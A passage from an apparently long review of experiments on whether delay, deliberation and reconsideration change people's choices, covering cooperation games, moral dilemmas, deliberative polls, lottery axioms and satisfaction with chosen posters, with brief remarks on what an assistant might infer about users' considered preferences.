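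The delay-only group chose much like the immediate group, so the passing of an hour doesn't explain the difference. The advance-choice group tested whether those who waited had made a patient plan at the start and stuck to it, since people often find it easier to be patient about the future than about the present. If they had, people who had to commit themselves at the start should have chosen the same way. Instead, the advance-choice group put off significantly more work than the people who waited, and differed from the immediate group by only a quarter as much.

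Participants at home could have asked someone for advice during the hour, so Imas and colleagues repeated the comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and conversation. The wait still increased the number of tasks people did first by 14 per cent, compared with 17 per cent online. It didn't improve their scores on reasoning puzzles they hadn't seen beforehand (1.97 correct answers out of three without the wait and 2.00 with it). The hour seems to have made people think about this particular choice without making them more careful in general.

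Imas and colleagues suggest that people who waited made fewer mistakes because they had time to imagine how each schedule would feel. That would explain why the effect of waiting was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when postponing tasks didn't increase their number. But the researchers couldn't rule out an equally large effect there. Some people also liked to finish early. When offered 40 tasks in the first hour or 35 in the second, 45 per cent chose the 40. Waiting may have strengthened that preference in some people as well as correcting mistakes in others.

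### Coupons for flour

In a third experiment, 258 customers of a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, each received a coupon for a bag of flour. The coupon gained another bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Some customers could use it immediately, while others had to wait until the next day, when it was worth one bag and the daily increases began. Of those who could use it immediately, 25 per cent took the single bag at the earliest opportunity, compared with 9 per cent of those who had to wait.

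The wait may not fully explain the result of this experiment. Customers who could use the coupon immediately were already in the shop, whereas everyone in the other group had to come back anyway. People may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later, which would have mattered only to those who could use it immediately. The effect was no smaller after the researchers controlled for how far customers lived from the shop and how much they trusted others, but they still treat this experiment as weaker evidence than the other two.

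The wait also didn't increase the average amount of flour people received. Among customers who didn't cash in at the first opportunity, those who had been made to wait cashed in 0.73 days sooner than the others. Since nobody could gain more than four extra bags, this is enough to cancel the benefit of fewer people taking just one. Most of the customers who had to wait left with four bags, while those who could have cashed in immediately were more likely to hold out for five. Both amounts were available four days after receiving the coupon, so perhaps many customers planned to return on a particular day, whatever the coupon was worth. The wait discouraged the most impatient choice, but we can't infer that it made customers more patient overall.

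Delays can also do good without changing anyone's mind. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that waiting periods for handguns reduce gun homicides by as much as 17 per cent. A buyer might reconsider during the wait, or he might still want the gun just as much but no longer be in the quarrel that made him dangerous.

### Generosity under a ten-second deadline

Far more experiments have examined whether deliberation makes people selfish. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that it often does. They argued that cooperating usually benefits the person who does it in everyday life, because people meet again and remember who helped. In their view, people therefore cooperate by habit, even with strangers they will never meet again, until they stop to think and notice that this time it costs them money.

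They tested this with a game for four anonymous players, each of whom gets $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If a player contributes $c$ dollars and all four together contribute $C$, that player ends up with

$$4-c+\tfrac{1}{2}C \text{ dollars}.$$

Each dollar a player contributes earns the group $2 but returns only 50 cents to that player. If everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the others contribute everything, that player leaves with $10 and the others with $6 each.

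Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. In the laboratory version, those who met the deadline contributed 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited as instructed. But the researchers excluded about half of the people under time pressure in the 2012 experiments because they answered too late.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories. They published their analysis plan in advance. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more people contributed under time pressure than after a delay.

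| | Only people who kept to the time limits | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 15.3 | 8.6 |
| 21 laboratories | 10.4 | −0.4 |

Excluding people who miss the deadline can create a difference between the groups even if the deadline has no effect on choices. Suppose half the population decides quickly and gives 70 per cent, the other half decides slowly and gives 50 per cent, and the instructions don't change what anyone gives. The exclusion leaves only the quick half in the deadline group, which averages 70 per cent. Nearly everyone manages to wait ten seconds, so the group told to wait keeps both halves and averages 60 per cent. The deadline then seems to increase giving by 10 percentage points.

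Rand argues that people who ignore a deadline haven't been hurried, so including them hides the real effect. This is a reasonable worry, since only 34 per cent of those under time pressure in the replication met the deadline. But if the deadline had raised contributions by 10.4 points among those who met it and had no effect on anyone else, the overall average should have risen by about 3.5 points. The results rule out an average effect larger than about 1.9 points, so selection more plausibly explains most of the gap.

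Isler, Maule and Starmer, in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), tried to avoid the problem by getting more people to answer in time. They let 935 British participants practise with the on-screen slider, then rewarded them for keeping to the limits. Most complied, and cooperation was higher under time pressure. The researchers describe this as the first such result from a group independent of Rand's, counting 12 earlier independent studies that had not found it.

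### What the pooled experiments found

Pooling the experiments gives a less favourable result. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand combined 67 studies of games where cooperating cost people money. He found 17.3 per cent more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, a difference of roughly 6 percentage points in the share of their money that people gave. The studies encouraged intuition with deadlines and other methods, such as making people memorise digits while they decided.

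Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, updated the analysis to 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and included people who had missed deadlines. The average effect fell to 2.2 points and depended on six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. That instruction raised contributions by about 15 points. Without those six experiments, the average effect was 1 point, or 4 cents for someone with $4 to give, and was no longer statistically significant.

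Perhaps asking people to follow their hearts was the only method that worked. Kvarven and colleagues think it more likely that participants took this request as a hint to be nice, and a request to use their brains as a hint to look after themselves. Rand's theory gave no reason to expect that asking people to follow their hearts would succeed where deadlines failed. Kvarven and colleagues also found no sign that effects were larger in experiments where more people followed the instructions, which weakens the argument that poor compliance hid a real effect. Isler's experiment was already among the 82.

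Still, a failed deadline experiment provides little evidence about longer deliberation. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, points out that participants can usually spend as long as they like reading the instructions, so they may have decided before the clock starts. Ten seconds may also be long enough to think through a simple game.

Imas and colleagues cite an experiment with a longer wait, by the economist Steffen Andersen and his collaborators, in which time to reflect changed neither how much people gave away nor how much they cheated. This makes it less likely that generosity experiments found so little effect only because ten seconds was too short. The people dividing up tasks had something to work out during their hour, but someone deciding how much to give a stranger may understand the choice just as well at the start.

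### Changes that cancel out

Deliberation could change many people's choices and still have an average effect near zero, if it makes some people more generous and others less so. Researchers can check for this by asking the same person twice. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, made people give a first answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses in a grid, so they had little chance to deliberate. Participants then answered the same question again with no time limit.

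The researchers used three games with real money. In the dictator game, people chose between an almost equal split with a stranger, such as 51 points to 49, and one that favoured themselves, such as 61 to 39. In the ultimatum game, they decided whether to accept a small share of someone else's money or reject it, which left both players with nothing. The researchers counted rejection as the less selfish choice because it punished an unfair offer at the player's own expense. The third game was a two-person version of the common-pot game. The table gives the percentage of all answers that changed in each direction.

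| Game | Became more selfish | Became less selfish | Changed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 7.6 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Ultimatum | 8.9 | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| Common pot | 10.6 | 6.1 | 16.7 |

Only about one answer in six or seven changed, and some of those changes cancelled each other out. In the common-pot game, more people became selfish than became generous, as Rand's theory predicts, but most people who ended up selfish had been selfish from the start.

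People might have repeated their first answer to look consistent. To test this, Bago and colleagues asked separate groups only once, without a deadline or a memory task. In every game, the share of selfish answers in these groups was within 7 percentage points of the share among second answers. A wish to look consistent therefore probably didn't hide a large shift in one direction, though it could have hidden changes that cancelled each other out.

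In four further experiments, people had to think for at least ten seconds before giving their second answer, and three of these also made it harder to think about the first answer. Even so, only 6 to 25 per cent of selfish final answers followed an unselfish first answer, and 20 to 28 per cent of unselfish final answers followed a selfish one.

Participants rated their first decision as harder when they later changed it. This fits the researchers' view that most people have competing impulses and that deliberation changes the outcome mainly when the impulses are about equally strong. It also makes the changes harder to interpret, because someone who is almost evenly torn might change her answer after noticing something important, or because she would answer differently every few minutes anyway. The average person's answers followed the same pattern in roughly three-quarters of the rounds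 of a game, so they weren't random, but people may still have wavered somewhat.

### Moral dilemmas answered twice

Changes seemed more likely in moral dilemmas. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a footbridge into its path. According to an influential theory, people first react that pushing him would be wrong, and need to deliberate to conclude that saving five lives matters more. If so, people should shift toward saving the larger number when they answer a second time.

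Bago and De Neys tested this with the same two-answer method in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). Some people changed their minds, but in more than 70 per cent of the cases where people finally chose to save more lives, they had already chosen this in their first answer, under time pressure and with a pattern to remember. Most of those who favoured the greater good therefore hadn't needed to deliberate to choose it.

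*Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024) also found that time pressure had no overall effect on which option people chose in moral dilemmas. But asking people to think about their reasons may have a more specific effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which people who considered the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but not more sensitive to consequences or more willing to act. This is nearly the opposite of what the theory about the footbridge predicts, but it fits the poster experiment, where giving reasons changed choices even though the control group had just as much time.

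*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024) reports a pooled analysis of a broader range of moral and social choices, in which intuition favoured avoiding harm to oneself, avoiding harm to others and refusing to end up with less than others. Deliberation may therefore weaken a tendency to protect oneself in some situations, even if it has little effect on generosity overall. To predict what someone would choose after more thought, a designer would need to know which of these tendencies the situation brought out.

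### Thinking longer when more is at stake

The people in these experiments had little reason to think hard, since most could win or lose only small amounts. The economist Benjamin Enke and his collaborators tested how much the size of the stakes matters in an experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi, published in 2023. Some students were paid nothing for good answers, some could earn an ordinary laboratory bonus, and some could earn a hundred times that bonus, more than a month's income.

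The questions tested four common errors, including anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it, and ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Students who could win the largest sums took about 40 per cent longer to answer than the others, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

The students had strong reason to get the answers right and spent the extra time trying, so lack of effort wasn't their main problem. Someone who doesn't realise that a number is irrelevant can think about it for another minute and still rely on it. This fits Isler and Yilmaz's finding that training people to recognise common biases improved their reasoning more than telling them to think carefully did.

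People may still benefit from thinking about important personal choices. The students were answering questions that had right answers, and they couldn't look anything up or come back later. The teacher also has a reason to take her time because she is paying rent, but her view of the flats changed because she visited at night and calculated the commute. If she had spent the week going over what she had seen on the Saturday morning, she might have become more confident in her first choice without learning whether it suited her.

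### A weekend of information and discussion

The largest changes occurred when people received new information, heard opposing arguments and talked to each other for several days. The political scientist James Fishkin has organised such events, called deliberative polls, for decades. Researchers ask a representative sample for their opinions, bring them together to discuss the issues, then ask the same questions again.

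One of these events, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Participants received briefing material with arguments for and against proposals, talked in small groups with a moderator, and put questions to experts and politicians. A control group of voters who didn't attend answered the same questions before and after the weekend, so the researchers could separate the weekend's effects from those of the news.

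Opinions shifted a great deal on some of the most divisive proposals. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 per cent to 40. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60 per cent to 20. Fishkin and his collaborators found that the two parties generally moved closer together, and that opinions changed much more than in the control group.

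These changes are far larger than any in the deadline experiments, but we can't infer from them how much deliberation contributed on its own. Participants also learned what the proposals would cost and how they might work, and they spent days with people they might otherwise have avoided. A Republican who met an immigrant in her group may have changed her mind because of his story, because of a fact in the briefing, or because it felt unkind to disagree with him. The organisers also chose the experts and approved the briefing material, and a different selection might have shifted opinions in a different direction. To separate these influences, researchers could give some people only the briefing and let others discuss the issues without it.

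The people who came had also agreed to spend a weekend talking about politics with strangers, so they may have been unusually willing to listen. The same event might change fewer minds among people who would have refused the invitation.

About a year later, Fishkin and his collaborators found that participants still differed from the control group in both how they intended to vote in the 2020 election and how they voted. The researchers attribute this partly to participants becoming more engaged in politics. That could happen even if participants didn't keep the opinions they held when the weekend ended. For example, someone could go back to her old view of immigration and still follow the campaign more closely than before.

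### Whether people approved of the change

None of the experiments on dividing up work or sharing money reports asking people whether they stood by a choice that deliberation had changed. Imas and colleagues surveyed participants at the end of the session, but reported only their answers about how they had spent their free time. The 21 laboratories in the replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues asked people to justify their contributions and tested whether they understood the game. A person can give a good justification for a contribution she would rather have kept, so these justifications don't measure endorsement. Bago and colleagues asked people how hard they found their decisions.

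The two-answer experiments still provide some indirect evidence. People were free to replace a hurried answer a few moments later, and they kept about 85 per cent of them. This endorses their first choices only weakly, because they had learned nothing new in between. The researchers did not follow up on the roughly 15 per cent of answers that changed, which they could have done by asking the same question again the next day. If most people who had switched kept their second answer, deliberation would have led them to a more stable choice. If half of them went back to the first, an assistant's correct forecast of the second answer would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

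In the work experiments, the argument that people chose better after waiting depends on the number of tasks. Most people would presumably rather count zeros in 40 tables than in 60, but almost half of them accepted five extra tasks to get the work over with, so they didn't care only about the total. Imas and colleagues could have asked each person at the end of the third hour whether they would divide the work the same way again. By then, someone who had put off 60 tasks would have known what doing them was like.

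The voting results from America in One Room cover a longer period, but they don't show whether participants approved of how their opinions had changed. Researchers could test this directly by showing participants, a year later, their answers from before and after the weekend, without saying which were which, and asking which set they agreed with. They would also need to ask the control group the same question about its own two sets of answers, since political opinions can change in a year without a weekend of discussion.

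## Whether people revise choices that conflict with their own principles

Economists who study choices between lotteries have come closer to measuring endorsement by letting people compare their choices with rules they say they want to follow.

Suppose the teacher prefers the bright flat to the quiet one, the quiet one to a cheap one by the station, and the cheap one to the bright one. A friend points out that her preferences go in a circle. She can change one of them, decide that she doesn't mind the circle, or leave the matter unresolved. In the laboratory version, participants say which axioms they want their choices to satisfy, then choose between lotteries on which people often break those axioms. Afterwards they see the axiom and the choice side by side, and can change the choice, give up the axiom, do both or do neither.

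Letting people revise either their lottery choice or the rule it breaks is the most direct laboratory test of endorsement, because they judge for themselves which one was wrong. Someone who changes the choice treats it as a mistake, while someone who gives up the rule stands by the choice. People who change nothing are harder to interpret, since they may accept the conflict, fail to understand it or be tired.

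### A worse lottery that people may have reason to want

People don't always break rules out of carelessness. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) offered students in Bonn two lotteries. L1 pays €0 with a 38 per cent chance, €9 with a 42 per cent chance and €30 with a 20 per cent chance. L2 pays the same sums with chances of 42, 38 and 20 per cent.

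Under the axiom of dominance, people should prefer one lottery to another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely to do so for some amount. L1 and L2 have the same chance of paying €30, but L1 has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least €9, against 58 per cent for L2. L1 is therefore better under this axiom, and it pays 36 cents more on average.

But one random number decides what both lotteries pay, so people can also compare them case by case.

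| Chance of this case | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

In the last case, someone who took L1 gets nothing and knows that L2 would have paid €30. L2 never falls that far behind, since the most it can lose by is €21. A person who especially dislikes large misses may therefore want L2. As an illustration, suppose she weighs each gap by its square. The case for each lottery is then

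$$\text{L1: } 0.20(21)^2+0.42(9)^2\approx 122, \qquad \text{L2: } 0.18(9)^2+0.20(30)^2\approx 195,$$

and she prefers L2. Theorists disagree about whether it is rational to give regret this much influence, but it is at least a reason that she could state and defend.

In an earlier experiment with smaller sums, 42 per cent of 90 people chose L2. When Herweg and colleagues showed 112 students only the totals, nobody chose it. The case-by-case table may give people a reason to want L2, or may only make it harder to notice that L2 is worse. We can't tell which from the number of people who choose L2, so we need to know what they do when they see the rule.

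### From arguments to two versions of one choice

Researchers first studied this by talking to people. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make choices, read arguments for and against several axioms, and discuss them with an expert for about half an hour. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) report in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that most of the executives' choices fitted the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. But the executives may have worked out which answers the expert preferred.

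In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They studied 29 people making imaginary choices, including some like the pair on which Savage had corrected himself. Savage's axiom requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common, such as the 89 lottery tickets on which his gambles paid the same. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) that few people changed their choices even after reading an explanation of how they had broken the axiom.

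In a second experiment, people read the arguments for and against the axiom before choosing. They found the argument against it more convincing, yet most of them made choices consistent with the axiom on the problem like Savage's.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways without arguing for any axiom. In one question, for example, a student might face a 50 per cent chance of going on to a second 50–50 gamble. In another, the researchers had multiplied out the chances, so each outcome of that second gamble was shown with a 25 per cent chance. If a student chose differently in the two versions, the researchers showed both answers on one screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.

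The students who came to both sessions of the experiment changed inconsistent answers to matching ones 46 per cent of the time. They changed only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that already matched, so they weren't changing answers merely because they were asked about them. This check is limited, however, because the two kinds of pairs were presented differently. Matching answers gave students no reason to think anything was wrong, whereas students with inconsistent answers read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues later recommended replacing "but" with "and".

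Two to four weeks after the first session, 237 students returned for a second. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible cases. Circular preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. The exception was an axiom that options a person has passed up should not affect her choice among those that remain. Students broke it about as often at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the start (13.9 per cent), so some of them may really care about what they gave up.

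When students explained why they had changed an answer, 46 per cent of the explanations were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 per cent were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms. But we would also expect the second explanation if students were constructing their preferences during the experiment, in which case their first answers were not mistakes.

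The return visit is a rare check on whether revised choices last. Without any reconsideration, students made the same choice in both sessions 68.1 per cent of the time. Their revised choices at the end of each session matched 72.2 per cent of the time. Most students faced different sums of money on the second visit, which would have lowered both figures, but among those who faced the same sums the match still rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. Reconsidering made students only slightly more consistent from one month to the next, although it made them much more consistent within a session.

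### Letting people choose the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know which principles people accept before seeing a conflict. They presented 110 students, mostly from Ohio State University, with six axioms, using coloured circles to represent lotteries. For each axiom, students could either have a choice made for them according to the axiom or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings. For instance, a student who selected transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C.

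To test whether students would agree to any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Students chose the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent.

Wanting to follow a rule did not help students follow it. Those who had picked an axiom broke it in 30 per cent of the relevant questions, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Later experiments found the same thing. Knowing which principles a user accepts would therefore do little to help an assistant predict how often her choices fit them.

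The students then saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and a choice they had made. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of all conflicts.

| Response | Axioms (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choice to fit | 47 | 20 |
| Gave up the rule | 13 | 35 |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37 | 33 |
| Something else | 3 | 11 |

When students resolved a conflict between an axiom and a lottery choice by changing only one of them, they changed the choice 79 per cent of the time. With rules that were the opposite of the axioms, they did so 36 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck take the difference as evidence that many violations of the axioms are mistakes. But 36 per cent is high for rules that they designed to be unattractive. Some students seem to have changed a choice just to match a rule they had picked, and this probably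 also explains some of the revisions toward the axioms.

The results also support automatic correction less strongly than the 79 per cent suggests. If an assistant had changed every choice that broke an axiom its user had accepted, it would have matched what these students did themselves in slightly under half of the cases.

Students corrected 78 per cent of their conflicts with the axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives by changing a lottery choice. Under this axiom, if you choose an option from a set of three, you should still choose it when one of the others is removed. For example, a person might choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. She breaks the axiom if she switches to the chance of $6 when the $7 option, which is plainly worse than the $10 one, is removed. Simonson's attraction effect produces the same kind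 of inconsistency. By revising, most students seem to have agreed that an inferior option shouldn't have influenced them.

Participants corrected only 29 per cent of their violations of dominance, even though it was the most popular axiom. They corrected 34 per cent of their violations of independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which of the two you prefer.

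Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again with 500 people online. They changed their lottery choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with the axiom and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite, which gives no sign that people were persuaded by the axiom itself. People with below-average scores on reasoning puzzles were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices to fit independence as to give it up (36 against 17 per cent), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27 and 30 per cent). If people revised because they understood the axiom, we might expect the better reasoners to favour it more. The weaker reasoners may instead have been less sure of their choices. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed them all.

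### How many of the six axioms hold up

The combined figures for all six axioms give extra weight to students with many conflicts and to axioms with several questions. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data to correct for this and then looked at each axiom separately. Students were reliably more likely to revise toward the axiom than toward its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

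These results don't show that people reject the other four axioms. One of them, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call consistency, requires people to choose the same way when they face the same question twice. Students changed their lottery choices in 79 per cent of conflicts with it, the highest share of all. But only 5 per cent of students had picked the opposite rule, so there was almost nothing to compare that share with. The evidence against independence is stronger, because the online experiment was larger and also found no difference.

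Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had picked this axiom and broken it corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations by changing a lottery choice, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but most violations of the axiom remained, even though it had some of the best earlier results. Just over half of the participants had also picked the opposite rule, compared with 12 per cent in the original laboratory experiment. Many of them probably did not understand what they were agreeing to, and people can't judge a choice to be a mistake under a rule they don't understand.

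### Arguments on both sides, or no rule at all

The economists Humphrey and Kruse used Slovic and Tversky's method with many more people and real money. Their main result, as described in an earlier version of Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), was that people began to violate Savage's axiom systematically after reading arguments for and against it. We therefore can't assume that people's choices will be more consistent after more thought.

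Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman (2024) instead let people revise their choices without mentioning a rule. Participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Citing an earlier version of the study, Benjamin and colleagues report that a measure of consistency with expected utility, the standard theory built on these axioms, rose from 0.676 to 0.761 out of a maximum of 1. That is about a quarter of the possible improvement, though people might have improved more if they could have revised every choice. Since nobody told participants which answers would be consistent, a wish to please the researchers explains little of the change.

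In an experiment by Alexia Gaudeul and Paolo Crosetto, people made a first choice and could keep changing it for 20 seconds. The attraction effect appeared in their first choices but not in their final ones. Simonson had found a larger attraction effect among students who expected to justify their choices to classmates. The two results are compatible if extra time helps people ignore an inferior option, while expecting to justify a choice makes them look for one that is easy to defend.

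Writing down reasons has also made risky choices more consistent. Benjamin and colleagues describe two papers in which people chose between medical or similar programmes described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Writing down reasons first eliminated the effect of the description in one paper and reduced it in the other. This is a better result for written reasons than Wilson's posters gave, but the researchers checked whether people chose alike under the two descriptions, not whether they were later happy with their choices.

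### Counting people who never wanted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had picked a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues argue that this leaves out people who never accepted an axiom, who are the most likely to break it on purpose. In their own experiment, everyone could revise everything. They used four axioms and no opposite rules, and called the axioms "choice assistants", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to obey a "rule".

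The students were less willing than those in Ohio to let an axiom determine their choices. An average of 61 per cent did, ranging from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence, which requires that your preference between two lotteries stay the same when an outcome they share changes.

In the main experiment, 237 students each faced choices relevant to all four axioms, giving 948 student-axiom pairs. In 561 of these, the student never broke the axiom. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the student corrected it and wanted to follow the axiom at the end. They called it intentional if the student kept breaking the axiom and did not want to follow it at the end. There were 73 mistakes and 167 intentional violations, while another 147 pairs fitted neither definition. About 70 per cent of the violations that could be classified were therefore intentional.

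These definitions favour the finding. In about seven in ten of the cases counted as intentional, the student had not wanted the axiom at the start either, so they never faced a conflict with a principle of their own. A student could also turn down the assistant without rejecting the rule. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out about their own design, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it without help has little reason to hand over the choice. Other people like choosing for themselves. If such a student broke the axiom by accident and didn't bother to revise, Herweg and colleagues would count the violation as intentional.

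They also calculated the results for only those students who wanted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. The table shows the percentage of clear violations that were intentional.

| Axiom | All students | Students who first wanted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45 | 13 |
| Transitivity | 73 | 43 |
| Consistency | 75 | 45 |
| Branch independence | 91 | 63 |

The shares fall by about 30 percentage points. Violations of dominance are then mostly mistakes. For the other three axioms, the numbers of mistakes and intentional violations are too close to tell apart statistically.

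Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the first column measures whether people in general accept the axioms, while the second measures whether someone who accepts a principle will give up a choice that conflicts with it. The second is closer to whether she endorses her considered choice over her first one. On that question the evidence from Bonn is mixed, and it counts against revision much less than the 70 per cent figure suggests.

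Herweg and colleagues could classify 107 students by whether and why they broke axioms. About half of these (55) broke axioms intentionally, 26 broke them only by mistake, and 26 never broke them. The other 130 or so did not fit any of these groups, so most people may not have a single attitude to consistency.

### Why the experiments disagree

Counting different people explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Herweg and colleagues suspected that their display of the lotteries also mattered, because a case-by-case table makes it easy to see what one might regret, so they showed 112 students only the totals. Violations of dominance disappeared, but for the other three axioms, between 71 and 87 per cent of the clear violations were still intentional, about the same share as before.

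This strengthens the finding because the results can't depend entirely on a display that encourages regret. But it also weakens the finding, because regret was the main reason Herweg and colleagues gave for why somebody might sensibly break these axioms. Students who saw only totals could not have compared the lotteries case by case, so they must have had other reasons for keeping their choices, or no particular reason.

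The researchers also chose different lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested dominance with choices such as this one:

| Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $2 |
| 5% chance of $16 | 5% chance of $3 |
| 85% chance of $19 | 90% chance of $19 |

B is the same as A except that half of the chance of $2 becomes a chance of $3 and the $16 becomes $19, but A looks better to anyone who compares the middle lines. Herweg and colleagues compare these lotteries to optical illusions, and it is hard to think of a good reason for wanting A. Yet students who had accepted dominance left 49 per cent of their conflicts with it unresolved. If people often keep a choice they have no good reason to make, keeping a choice is weak evidence that they endorse it. The same applies to the intentional violations in Bonn.

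Nielsen and Rehbeck's students may not have understood why their choices broke the rule, since the diagram for dominance involved lotteries whose prizes were other lotteries. They may also have been tired, since some faced as many as 22 conflicts, one at a time. In a version of the experiment where students had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. Herweg and colleagues reduced the work by giving everyone four revision screens, each with all the choices relevant to one rule. A student could then see that she had broken the same rule twice, which might make her doubt either her choices or the rule.

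Studies can also use the same name for different rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck used "consistency" to mean answering an identical question the same way. Herweg and colleagues used it to mean treating two lotteries alike if they had the same totals, even when they paid out in different cases. Someone who fears regret has a reason to break the second rule but not the first, so the high rate of correction in Ohio doesn't contradict the high rate of intentional violations in Bonn.

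The hardest difference to resolve is experimenter demand, the pressure people feel to do what they think the researcher wants. Benjamin and colleagues argue that seeing a simple rule on a screen persuades people to accept it, while nothing on the screen reminds them why they might want to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck can reply that they presented the opposite rules in the same way and few students picked them. This shows that students didn't accept every rule they were offered, but not that they felt free to reject one that sounded sensible, because it is easy to turn down a rule that picks the option you like least.

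Researchers can't easily remove this pressure without creating another problem. Slovic and Tversky had already noticed that the more carefully a researcher explains an axiom, the more likely people are to think they should accept it. But if the researcher explains less, people may keep a choice that they would have changed had they seen what was wrong with it. Breig and Feldman's participants saw no rule, so their revisions are probably near the lower limit of how much people would revise. Revisions in experiments that display a rule with no argument against it may be closer to the upper limit. An assistant that points out a conflict to its user would face the same problem. The user might respond differently to "you chose the quiet flat, but last week you chose the bright one" if the assistant said "and" instead of "but".

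Benjamin and colleagues suggest also asking people whether they want to change a revised choice back to the original, which would reveal any tendency to think a choice better just because it was revised. The researchers could ask a month later, show the two choices in random order without saying which came first, and include a reason for each. If most people again picked the revised choice, we could be much more confident that they endorsed it and had not merely gone along with a rule on a screen.

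## Whether people are more satisfied later with choices they thought about longer

The students who revised their lottery choices had not yet experienced the outcome of either their original or their revised choices. Other researchers have asked people how they felt about a poster, treatment or job offer after they had received it. If deliberation leads people to things that suit them better, those who deliberated more should on average be more satisfied. In most of the randomised studies, they were about as satisfied as those who deliberated less. The best-known evidence that they are less satisfied is correlational, because it comes from people who decided for themselves how hard to search.

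### Posters chosen with a wandering mind

*Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering* reports a randomised experiment with 133 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student looked at five posters that people in a pretest had liked about equally. The researchers told one group to think carefully until they knew which poster they most preferred. They told a second group to let their minds wander until the poster they felt most drawn to came to mind, and gave a third group a poster at random.

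Every student then received a full-size print, rated it on a seven-point scale, and decided at each price from $1 to $15 whether to keep it or sell it back. One of those decisions was chosen at random and carried out, so students had a reason to answer honestly. In a separate survey, 101 Americans read the instructions for all three groups and predicted the results.

| | Thought carefully | Let their minds wander | Got a random poster |
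|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted liking | 6.26 | 5.62 | 3.56 |
| Actual liking | 5.69 | 5.67 | 4.01 |
| Predicted value | $10.99 | $9.22 | $5.73 |
| Actual value | $6.58 | $6.71 | $4.67 |

The first two groups chose different mixes of posters, so the instructions did change some choices, but both groups liked their posters equally well. With about 45 students in each of these groups, the results rule out an advantage for careful thought of more than about 0.4 points. The forecasters had expected an advantage of 0.64 points. They may have exaggerated the difference because they saw the instructions side by side, which makes people likely to rank them.

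The students gave their ratings within minutes, but in the 1993 poster experiment, the drop in satisfaction from giving reasons showed up only weeks later. Choice-induced preference change may explain part of the gap between the students who chose and those who didn't, and could have hidden a small difference between the careful and the wandering choosers.

### A three-second limit in a game of risk

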